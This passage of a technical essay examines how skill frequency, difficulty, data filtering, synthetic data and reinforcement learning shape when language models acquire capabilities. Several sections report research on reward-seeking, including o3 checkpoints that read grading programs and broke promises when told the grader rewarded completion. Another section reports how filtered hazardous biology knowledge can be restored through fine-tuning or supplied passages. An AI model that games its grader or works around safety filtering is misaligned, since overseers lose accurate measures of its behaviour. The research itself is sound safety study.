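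The simplest example of this effect is SignGD, an extreme relative of Adam that moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only to set the direction. Suppose a common skill pushes a parameter up with strength 0.9 and a rare skill pushes it down with strength 0.1. The parameter moves up by one full step, and the rare skill has no effect. Once the network has learned the common skill, only the downward push of 0.1 is left, but the parameter still moves down by one full step. Under plain gradient descent, that step would be a ninth as large as one driven by the common skill alone. In simulations with two skills, learning time for the rarer one grew roughly as 1/p under gradient descent, levelled off at twice the time for the common skill under SignGD, and grew more slowly than 1/p under Adam.

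Liu and colleagues summarise this competition in an equation. If uᵢ is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀),

where η is a learning rate and N₀ stands for effort lost to noise. The sum in the denominator covers every skill and shrinks as the network finishes the common ones, which speeds up learning of the rest. It follows from their solution that a network has half learned skill i at the time

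t = (U + 0.69 N₀/pᵢ) / η,

where U is the total amount of skill the network has learned by then, with each finished skill counting as 1. The first term depends on how many skills come earlier, and the second is the familiar 1/p.

In the Domino model, N₀ is zero and each skill is far rarer than the one before. The network learns one skill at a time and spends equally long on each, so learning time is proportional to a skill's rank instead of to 1/p. If frequencies follow a power law, rank grows as p^(−1/(α+1)). In the parity experiment with 500 subtasks, α was 0.4, so the Domino model predicts an exponent of −0.71, while the Quantization Model predicts −1. The networks in that experiment were trained with Adam, and the measured exponent was −0.81, between the two predictions. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several settings of Adam, the best-performing settings also gave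 scaling exponents between the two predictions. The optimiser therefore probably explains much of the earlier discrepancy.

The correction is smaller for language models. With α at 0.083, the Domino exponent is −0.92, and a skill 100 times rarer takes about 70 times as many steps instead of 100. With α at 0.283, the value Gu and colleagues fitted to their own models, it takes about 36 times as many. Both corrections are modest compared with the errors in measuring frequency.

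However, the Domino model's assumption that skills are learned one at a time is unlikely to hold for such a shallow power law. Around rank 33,000, where a skill helps with one prediction in a million, roughly 3,000 other skills are at most 10% more common. Nam and colleagues suggest that their model of independent skills fits real networks because a network learns skills of different frequencies in separate stages, which keeps the skills from interfering with one another. That explanation is also less convincing when thousands of skills are expected to be learned at about the same time.

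Some optimisers may even change which skills a network learns. Liu and colleagues simulated 40 skills competing for space in a model with ten parameters. Lion, an optimiser that also relies on the signs of gradients, tended to learn each skill either completely or not at all. It missed some frequent skills while learning some rarer ones.

### The order in which language models learn 91 tasks

All of these experiments used artificial data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* studies real language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, each at about 20 checkpoints. Of its 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running". The other 38 chain simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task counts as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed threshold, usually 80%.

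The models learned to copy text first, then to change letter case, then to change word forms, then to translate and recall facts. Multi-step arithmetic and other hard tasks came last. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. This agreement depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold to decide when a task has been learned. When the researchers instead counted a task as learned once a model reached half or 80% of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and some pairs were close to zero. They argue that this second definition is misleading because a weak model can meet it without being able to do the task.

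Composite tasks came after both of their components in 54 of 76 cases, before one component in 19, and before both in three. All three of those involved giving the first letter of a text, possibly because the simple version of the test asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite versions use a single word. Still, with exceptions in 29% of cases, a forecaster cannot treat the hardest component as a firm lower limit on when a capability will appear.

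The researchers also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, without using any results from that task. They represented each task by the model's internal activity while performing it, then predicted the task's learning curve from those of tasks with similar activity. On average, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation (R²), depending on the model. The average error in predicted accuracy was about 7 percentage points in some models and nearly 20 in the worst.

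When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 10 to 24 points, even though R² also rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. R² here is a squared correlation, so it can be high when a predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. The simple tasks therefore predicted fairly well when a composite skill would improve, but were a poor guide to how good the model would be at it.

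These predictions are of limited use for safety because the method excludes capabilities that no model has yet. The researchers computed a task's internal activity only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the model had to be able to do the task already. They also left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed. Most of these involved spelling words backwards, and accuracy on them stayed near zero throughout.

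### Difficulty at a fixed frequency

Measuring the effect of difficulty requires holding frequency constant. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a task that every training example exercises. The model receives a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d numbers, and must compute its answer from just one of them. Transformers do this with attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. The weights all start at 1/T, so the model learns from the relevant token very slowly at first. As the model gets better at computing the answer, it gains more from attending to the right token, and the extra attention in turn helps it compute the answer. The loss plateaus while this feedback builds up, then drops suddenly.

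In a simplified model, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to T√d. In a small transformer trained with Adam, it grew as

T^0.80 × d^1.29.

Learning therefore took about 40 times as long when the sequence was 100 times longer, even though the skill was useful in every example. With plain gradient descent, the delay was longer and depended more strongly on the task's difficulty.

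Zucchet and colleagues also tested a task closer to what language models do. The model reads a list of paired symbols, then one symbol from the list, and has to give its partner. The training time needed to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made training take almost five times as long. The researchers suspect the exponent is so high because the model has to learn two attention patterns at once.

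Finding a software flaw often requires connecting two distant lines in a long program. If delays of this kind occur in language models, such a skill would appear later than we would predict from its frequency in the training data. The length of the delay is hard to predict because the exponents changed with the optimiser, the architecture and the details of the task.

The arrangement of examples also affects how quickly a model learns. The model learned up to four times faster when the symbol it had to look up appeared several times in the same list, even when the test contained no such repetition. Asking about a few symbols more often than others made learning up to twice as fast. Too much repetition lowered test accuracy, because the model learned shortcuts such as choosing the most frequent answer. A model could therefore learn a skill at quite different speeds from two collections of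 text that use it equally often.

### Can effective frequency absorb all this?

A defender of skill-frequency models can reply that effective frequency, p/κ, already accounts for these findings through the conditional complexity κ. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* gives the example of computing x⁸, which is hard to learn directly but only takes three squarings for a network that can already square a number. Learning to square therefore lowers the κ of x⁸ without changing its frequency. The same reasoning applies to the composite parity task, where κ was low for networks that also trained on the simple tasks and very high for the others. κ also rises with sequence length and falls with repetition.

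The reply is coherent, but it makes the theory almost impossible to refute, because some set of κ values will fit any order of learning. A rare skill that appears early can be assigned a low κ, and a common skill that appears late can be assigned a high one. The theory makes predictions only when κ is estimated from something other than the learning time it is supposed to explain.

One way to avoid the problem is to change only the skill's frequency, keeping the skill and everything it depends on the same. The rule then predicts that halving p doubles the learning time, whatever the value of κ. Gu and colleagues came close to running this test with invented biographies, and the rule failed when biographies made up a small share of the data. They attributed the failure to limited storage space, which κ does not cover.

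Another option is to calculate κ from the structure of the task, as Zucchet and colleagues' power laws make possible for their task. Someone who has fitted the exponents on short sequences can predict the delay on longer ones before training a model on them. Forecasters need this kind of prediction, but it requires a known task with a measurable length and dimension. Nobody has a comparable formula for a skill such as spotting a memory error.

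A forecaster could also measure κ in small models and assume that it stays the same in large ones. The stable order of the 91 tasks gives this assumption some support, because it suggests that κ/p for one task relative to another changes little between models. But those were mostly easy tasks that models of a few billion parameters can learn. For a harder skill, κ depends on what else the larger model will know by then, so it can change a lot. In the composite parity task, networks with broad training typically needed at most 40 million examples of the task itself (a fifth of 200 million), while two billion were not enough for networks without it. The missing prerequisites therefore raised κ at least fiftyfold.

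*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* partly tests the theory on a less artificial problem. It analyses a small transformer that learned to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346, and splits what the model learned into separate components. The components learned later tended to be rarer and to involve changes to more parts of the network, as the theory predicts. However, both measurements came from the finished training run, and the theory remains untested on large language models. Its proponents also leave open whether a complex skill is learned as a single unit or combines many partly learned routines.

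Forecasting when a model will first be able to find software flaws would require the frequency and κ of each component skill, and an estimate of how well the model will combine them. A fiftyfold error in κ alone would change the predicted number of training steps by the same factor.

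## How data filtering, synthetic data and reinforcement learning change the frequencies

Even a forecaster who knew the frequency and difficulty of every component skill would know them for only one dataset. Skill-frequency models assume that the mixture of text stays the same as scale grows. In practice, developers change how often a skill is useful by deleting some kinds of text, adding others, and finishing with a stage of training in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks.

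### What a filter should do to a forecast

Filtering means deleting unwanted text before pre-training. How much it delays a skill depends on the share of the skill's uses it removes, which may be very different from the share of the dataset it removes. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example (α = 0.083, with parameters and steps growing together), the delays are as follows.

| Share of uses removed | Increase in data | Increase in compute |
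|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 84 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7,000 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 590,000 times |

If each generation of models used ten times as much compute as the last, removing 99% of a skill's uses from the training data would delay the skill by about four generations, and removing half would delay it by less than one. On this account, a filter that misses any uses can only delay the skill, though perhaps for longer than developers keep scaling up their models.

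Researchers at Anthropic and Stanford measured such a delay in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on data with individual tokens filtered out instead of whole documents, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. It did only slightly worse in related fields. The table gives the same delay for a filter that removes 99% of a skill's uses, but the paper measured loss on all medical text, not when a single skill appears.

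The filter also worked better on larger models, whereas the rule implies a constant delay. This may be because the filter catches specialised medical text more easily than everyday remarks about health. Larger models have already learned what they can from the everyday remarks, so they would lose more when the specialised text is missing.

### Two attempts to remove hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 relevant documents, and the stronger of their two filters deleted every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters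 from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The models trained on filtered data saw a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same amount.

Some test questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filter was deliberately broad, and when a classifier re-examined the documents flagged in the last 50 billion tokens of training data, it cleared nearly half of them.

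Filtering had a smaller effect in an Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a small language model to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered datasets of equal size. At the score cutoff they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Other abilities did not drop significantly.

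The two results are hard to compare, because Chen and colleagues set their cutoff to protect useful knowledge and their unfiltered model had learned little of the hazardous material. They also found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to the effect of filtering. When they added the classifier that scored best on artificial test documents as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained without any filter. A forecaster therefore can't use a classifier's published accuracy alone to estimate what share of uses the filter removes.

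In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed that the two studies agreed but found this hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He called for research on how the effect of filtering changes with scale.

### Whether the capability comes back

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either.

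This resistance may be largely due to how little text the attack used. If the flagged documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main stage of pre-training, and the attack put back less than 1% of that amount. Many facts in the attacker's text would have appeared only a few times, and Lu and Zhang's model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Someone with several billion tokens of relevant text might succeed. Few attackers have that much, but a developer could easily add it by accident in a later round of training on scientific papers.

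The knowledge is also easy to supply in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but left the models able to understand a passage about biology. If a model can search the web, how often a fact appears in its training data is therefore a poor guide to whether it can use that fact. An additional safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics stopped the models from using supplied passages, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

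Models can also use related text to fill gaps. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences that directly supported known facts and retrained their model, it still got 60% of those facts right. The evidence suggests that filtering delays the learning of facts, sometimes greatly, but leaves them recoverable. Filtering would probably be less effective against a skill such as finding software flaws, because much of that skill is ordinary programming, which no developer would want to delete.

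### Adding text on purpose

Developers often put extra specialised or instructional text into the last part of pre-training, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their final 50 billion tokens. A skill then has a different frequency at each stage. In Nam and colleagues' equation, learning depends on frequency multiplied by training time, so when the frequency varies, the natural replacement is the total number of uses so far:

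U = Σ pᵢDᵢ,

where pᵢ is the skill's frequency in stage i and Dᵢ is the number of tokens in that stage.

A small addition of data can account for most of this sum. Suppose a skill helps with one prediction in ten million in a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, which gives a million uses. The developer then adds 10 billion tokens of synthetic exercises, written by another model, in which the skill helps with one prediction in a thousand. The exercises add ten million uses, so they make up only 0.1% of the data but multiply the uses by 11. Under the same assumptions as in the table, this reduces the compute required about a hundredfold. In practice the reduction would probably be smaller, because synthetic exercises tend to resemble one another and a model learns less from near-duplicates than from new text.

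In their experiment on calculating slopes, Gu and colleagues deliberately raised the procedure's share of the training data, and accuracy rose sharply as the share increased. More recently, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to make models believe invented claims, such as that OpenAI's leadership requires double quotation marks in code. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 news articles, memos, academic papers and similar documents, totaling 10 million tokens. The researchers fine-tuned models on these documents and checked whether the models' programming style changed. In versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a particular party, the share of programs in a given style shifted by up to 97 percentage points, depending on which style the documents described as that party's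 preference.

Those 10 million tokens would be less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-token dataset. But 4,600 documents is far more than the few hundred appearances that were enough to learn a fact in the earlier experiments, and these documents came last in training. In early trials, models could state a new belief when asked but often did not act on it. Højmark and colleagues therefore left ordinary text out of the mixture and dropped a marker that had tied the belief to a particular context. A model can thus need fewer examples to recall something than to use it.

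Added text does not always have the intended effect. O'Brien and colleagues also mixed false information about hazardous biology into the training data to try to make their filtered models even less capable. Fine-tuning on it often raised the models' test scores instead. The researchers suspect that text that sounds like biology, even when wrong, made the models better at guessing the answers.

### Reinforcement learning and the frequency of reward

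After pre-training, developers train models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and an automatic grader scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model produces its own training examples, researchers have no fixed text in which to count a skill's uses. The relevant frequency is instead how often a strategy earns more reward than the alternatives across the training tasks, called environments.

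A strategy can earn reward only if the model tries it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s measure how much of a trait an attempt shows, and let ω be the attempt's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the score of a given attempt never changes, the trait's average level T changes by

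ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. The trait becomes more common if the attempts that show it tend to become more probable. For a strategy that an attempt either uses or does not, the equation becomes

Δq = q(1 − q)(ω₁ − ω₀),

where q is the share of attempts that use the strategy, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average values of ω for attempts with and without it. If q is zero, the change is zero, however well the strategy would have paid.

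Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and it earned reward only for correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Training did not reward following hints directly, but doing so had often coincided with a correct answer.

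The equation matched the measured changes closely because it is true by definition, and only sampling error can make the two sides differ. It can't forecast anything by itself, since calculating ω requires the model from after the training step. The experiment does show that small runs limit what a model can discover. Each run included 12,800 attempts, so a strategy that the model tried once in a million attempts would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in a given run.

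Recognising a test may be the skill whose frequency reinforcement learning changes most. It rarely helps a model predict ordinary text, but during reinforcement learning it helps whenever knowing what the grader checks raises the score. Højmark and colleagues studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. On tasks designed to reveal interest in the grader, these versions searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts. A forecaster who counted the skill only in web text would miss this practice.

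### Why varied training favours general strategies

Varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a training run includes a million attempts, divided equally among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one of them can be practiced in 100,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that number falls to 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all million attempts, provided that practice in one environment carries over to the others.

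*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal theory of how traits spread during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that, can score well in many environments. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on it more.

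*Physics of RL*, an essay based on a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and shows how this could produce a scaling law. In the model, an attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or skills specific to one environment. Each approach has its own chance of success, which improves with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts out more successful or improves fast enough to overtake the specific skills. This must happen before those skills become perfect, because reward-seeking then has no advantage. Adding environments helps reward-seeking spread in time if practice transfers well between them. The number of environments needed rises as the initial probability of reward-seeking falls, roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes.

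This closely parallels the rule linking frequency to scale in pre-training. However, the essay assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward never helps a model do it while thinking about reward, and that effects from different environments simply add up. Its author advises against taking the details too seriously until someone has tested them.

### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

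Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who valued honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise.

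The copies of a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader also tended to rise during the run across 14 coding evaluations, by varying amounts. Results changed much less in comparisons between users, leadership and the law, which involved no grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

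These results fit the prediction that reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, but they come from one run. They also do not isolate the role of variety, because Højmark and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models on fewer environments. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Differences in the amount or variety of training, or between the models themselves, could explain this.

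Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that could earn equally high reward, and that none of them is certain to arise. If training rewards them all equally, the frequency of reward can't determine which one a model acquires, but small differences in how often the model tried each strategy at the start could. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics, which let pre-training data indirectly influence what reinforcement learning produces.

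### What a frequency model for this stage would have to measure

A simple case shows which quantities matter. Suppose a strategy earns a extra units of reward on a fraction f of attempts and makes no difference on the rest, and that practice transfers perfectly between environments. If each training step changes probabilities in proportion to this average advantage, the Price equation gives the same S-curve as Nam and colleagues' model of pre-training. The number of steps before the model uses the strategy half the time is

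t = ln(1/q₀ − 1) / (ηaf),

where q₀ is the share of attempts that use the strategy at the start and η is a learning rate.

Halving f doubles the training time, just as halving a skill's frequency does in pre-training. The starting share, q₀, matters much less, since lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the time. But if the run is too short for the strategy to appear even once, the formula no longer applies, and the model never learns the strategy.

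In a real run, *a* shrinks as the model finds other ways to earn reward, and transfer is only partial. *Physics of RL* therefore proposes measuring each strategy's initial probability, its advantage in success rate, how quickly it improves with practice, and how well the strategy and the skill at using it transfer between environments. It would be best to start with small models designed for the purpose, because researchers could set some of these quantities themselves. A forecaster would also need to know which environments the developer plans to use and how the graders score attempts, including any grading mistakes that reward cheating.

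The early part of a reinforcement learning run may help predict some of its later effects. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the main parameter changes followed a nearly straight path in experiments with 13 models and 10 algorithms. Extending that path from an early stretch of training preserved more than 96% of the reasoning performance reached by the full run. However, this method only works once a run has begun, and it would probably miss a strategy that the model has not yet tried.

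The starting probability of those strategies is also hard to measure. If a developer samples a million attempts from the model before reinforcement learning and finds no cases of a dangerous strategy, the strategy's true frequency could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. At that frequency, a training run with 100 million attempts would include about 300 cases, and each could earn reward.

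## Sharp jumps that the total loss does not show

Even if all five premises held and a forecaster knew roughly when a model would acquire a dangerous skill, the developer would want an early sign of it, either during training or in the previous, smaller model. Every developer tracks the total loss, but a rare skill barely affects it. The amount of warning therefore depends on how abruptly the skill appears and whether anyone is testing for it.

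### A rare skill's mark on the loss

If a skill helps with a fraction p of predictions and lowers the loss on each by g nats, acquiring it lowers the average loss by pg. For a skill that is useful on one token in ten million and saves 3 nats each time, this is

10⁻⁷ × 3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

A saving of 3 nats, which makes the right token about 20 times as probable, is probably an overestimate. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens during training and found a median drop of about 0.8 nats.

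Ordinary variation between training runs is far larger. Two runs with the same data and settings end at slightly different losses if their parameters start from different random values or the data arrive in a different order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 nats among five such runs, each with 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens. Changing only the random start, or only the data order, produced nearly as much variation. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), pairs of runs with 124 million parameters differed by about 0.01 on average over training. Some runs in that study still differed by about 0.002 even though they shared the random start and data order and had settings chosen so that their loss curves should coincide.

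A standard deviation of 0.008 is about 27,000 times the effect of the rare skill. To detect the skill by comparing average losses, a researcher would need roughly six billion runs with it and six billion without. Large models trained on more data may vary less, but surely not by enough to make the skill detectable this way.

Watching the total loss during a single run does not reveal the jump either. If the loss falls as S^−0.05, where S is the number of steps, and is 2.5 nats near the end of a million-step run, it is falling by about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ nats per step. Acquiring the rare skill lowers the loss by only as much as two or three ordinary steps do.

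On the tokens that use the skill, however, the loss falls by the full 3 nats, and a few dozen of them would be enough to detect the drop. Those tokens are hard to find, because a random sample of ten million tokens would contain one on average.

### Individual tokens beneath a smooth curve

Experiments confirm that the total loss can fall smoothly even when the losses on individual tasks drop abruptly. When the networks in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* learned 64 parity tasks, the loss on each task dropped sharply at a different time. The drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on the median task.

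Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary text and code, using more than 110 training runs with up to about 6 billion parameters. The longest run trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. At many checkpoints in that run, they recorded the model's loss on each token of a fixed validation set. The loss on a typical token stayed level, fell during a limited stretch of training, and levelled off again. They fitted an S-curve to each token and took the midpoint as its learning time. The number of tokens learned at a given time declined over training, roughly following a power law. They could reconstruct how fast the total loss fell at each point in training from the learning times and the average shape of a drop. The reconstruction also worked when they varied the amount of data or the model size.

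On average, models learned rare tokens later, along with tokens that they can predict only from a long context. Of the kinds of text compared, models learned code last. This fits the idea that models learn common and easy things first. It is weaker evidence that learning is indivisible, because the fitted curve captures only the main drop in loss for each token. Michaud and colleagues had found that the loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes, which a curve with a single drop would miss.

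### Splitting the loss on a single token

If several skills improve the same prediction at different times, even the loss on one token can look smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* deals with this by dividing up the loss according to how the parameters move. The method first chooses a set of directions in which the training loss curves steeply, adding new ones at intervals during training. Between two checkpoints, the change in loss on example x that comes from movement along direction b is approximately

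(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the parameters moved along b),

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate curve for each example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples whose curves along the same direction have a similar shape.

The researchers tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers, which requires carrying a 1 from the previous column. They first grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves. This largely separated the digits by position but did not isolate carrying, since at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. When they used the split curves, 97% of the digits in one group involved a carry. The average loss had flattened by step 1,000. After that point, 35.5% of the groups from the split curves had a sudden change, compared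 with none of the groups from the ordinary curves.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups with a recognisable grammatical pattern, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In some cases, the loss fell for one group while it rose for another. Along one direction, for example, it fell for nouns that rename the noun before them and rose for similar nouns in lists. Changes like these partly cancel in the average loss.

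This is good evidence that a flat or smooth loss can hide sudden learning, at least in small models. The method has two weaknesses for detecting a rare, dangerous skill. The researchers analysed 12,600 tokens of Wikipedia, and if a skill helps with one token in ten million, a sample of that size has about a 1 in 800 chance of including such a token. They also chose directions by the curvature of the average loss, which such a skill hardly affects. A developer could instead analyse tokens chosen because they use the skill, but then simply measuring the loss on those tokens might be enough.

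### How long a jump takes

A developer who does test for the skill will see it coming only if some model or checkpoint falls within the transition. The S-curve that Nam and colleagues derived for the strength of a skill gives the length of that transition. Solving it for the time at which the skill reaches a fraction r of full strength gives

t(r) = [ln(1/r₀ − 1) + ln(r/(1 − r))] / (λp),

where r₀ is the strength at the start, p is the skill's frequency and λ is a constant. If the skill starts at 0.1% of full strength, the ratio between the times at which it reaches 90% and 10% is

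(ln 999 + ln 9) / (ln 999 − ln 9) = 9.10 / 4.71 ≈ 1.9.

Both λ and p cancel, so although a rare skill takes more steps to rise than a common one, each reaches 90% after about 1.9 times as many steps as it took to reach 10%. The ratio depends on the starting strength, which nobody knows for a skill in a language model. It is 2.8 if the skill starts at 1% and 1.4 if it starts at one in a million.

Successive generations of models are usually further apart than this. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example (α = 0.083, with parameters and steps growing together), 1.9 times the steps corresponds to about 3.6 times the compute. If each generation uses ten times as much compute as the last, and the transition is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale of compute, there is a 45% chance that one model will have less than 10% of the skill and the next more than 90%. With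 a hundredfold gap between generations, the chance is 72%.

Checkpoints within a run are much closer together. If a skill reaches 90% of full strength at the last step, it reached 10% about halfway through the run and 1% about a quarter of the way through. Under this model, a developer who ran a sensitive enough test for the skill on checkpoints would have a large part of the run to react.

Real transitions may be more abrupt than the equation predicts. According to the equation, a skill that is half learned at step 50,000 takes about 32,000 steps to go from 10% to 90%. In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the probability of the correct token typically jumped within 1,000 steps. The measure could partly explain the difference, since a token's probability can change quickly while the internal signal behind it grows steadily. But Wang and colleagues' results also suggest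 more abrupt transitions. They reconstructed the total loss from drops of one standard shape, shifted to each token's learning time but not stretched. In the equation, a skill that arrives ten times later also takes ten times longer to rise. If late drops are as short as early ones, rare skills will appear with less warning than the equation suggests.

### Is the jump in the model or in the score?

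Some jumps exist only because of how researchers score the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that this explains most reported cases of emergence. The cause is the same multiplication of probabilities that made the ten-step attack seem to appear suddenly. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability q, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability q⁵. As q rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A small test makes the jump look sharper. If q is 10%, the model gets one answer in 100,000 right, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

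Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only exactly right answers, the models improved suddenly on problems with longer answers. When they counted how many digits they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily. Testing on many more questions showed that even the small models got some answers exactly right.

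The researchers then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there were measured with one of two scores, which credit either an exact match or the right choice in a multiple-choice question. For the LaMDA family of models, they replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

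Where this explanation holds, forecasters can get earlier warning by using a finer-grained score. The ability still appears just as suddenly in practice, because an attack that is 80% correct usually fails.

The explanation also assumes that the error on each token falls smoothly as models grow. Under skill-frequency models it need not, and several experiments have found jumps in continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters on one mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 tests, performance improved steadily as the total loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), all the models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For the exam questions,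 the probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, though Du and colleagues argued that this did not always reflect improvement at the task.

Du and colleagues found that the total loss tracked performance on broad tests that draw on many skills, in models trained on the same data. But if a developer put ten times as many uses of one rare skill in the training data, the total loss would hardly change, while the skill could appear much earlier. Du and colleagues also found that performance rose gradually after the threshold instead of jumping, so "emergence" in their sense is a change of slope.

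The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others, and the evidence supports this. A forecaster should use a continuous score wherever possible, but can't rely on it to make every ability predictable.

### Abilities that disappear and return

The jumps described so far were lasting changes, but Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found behaviour that switches on and off while the loss looks stable. In one test, the model sees sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then one whose answer is 8. It can either work out the last sum or continue the pattern and answer 4. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

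Wen and colleagues saw similar swings when they compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so the scoring method did not cause the swings. A single training step had a negligible effect, even with a high learning rate, and averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Performance on ten standard datasets stayed stable throughout. The researchers suggest that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for limited space in the network, and that the outcome may depend on recent training data. They cite Gu and colleagues' knapsack argument, which is similar.

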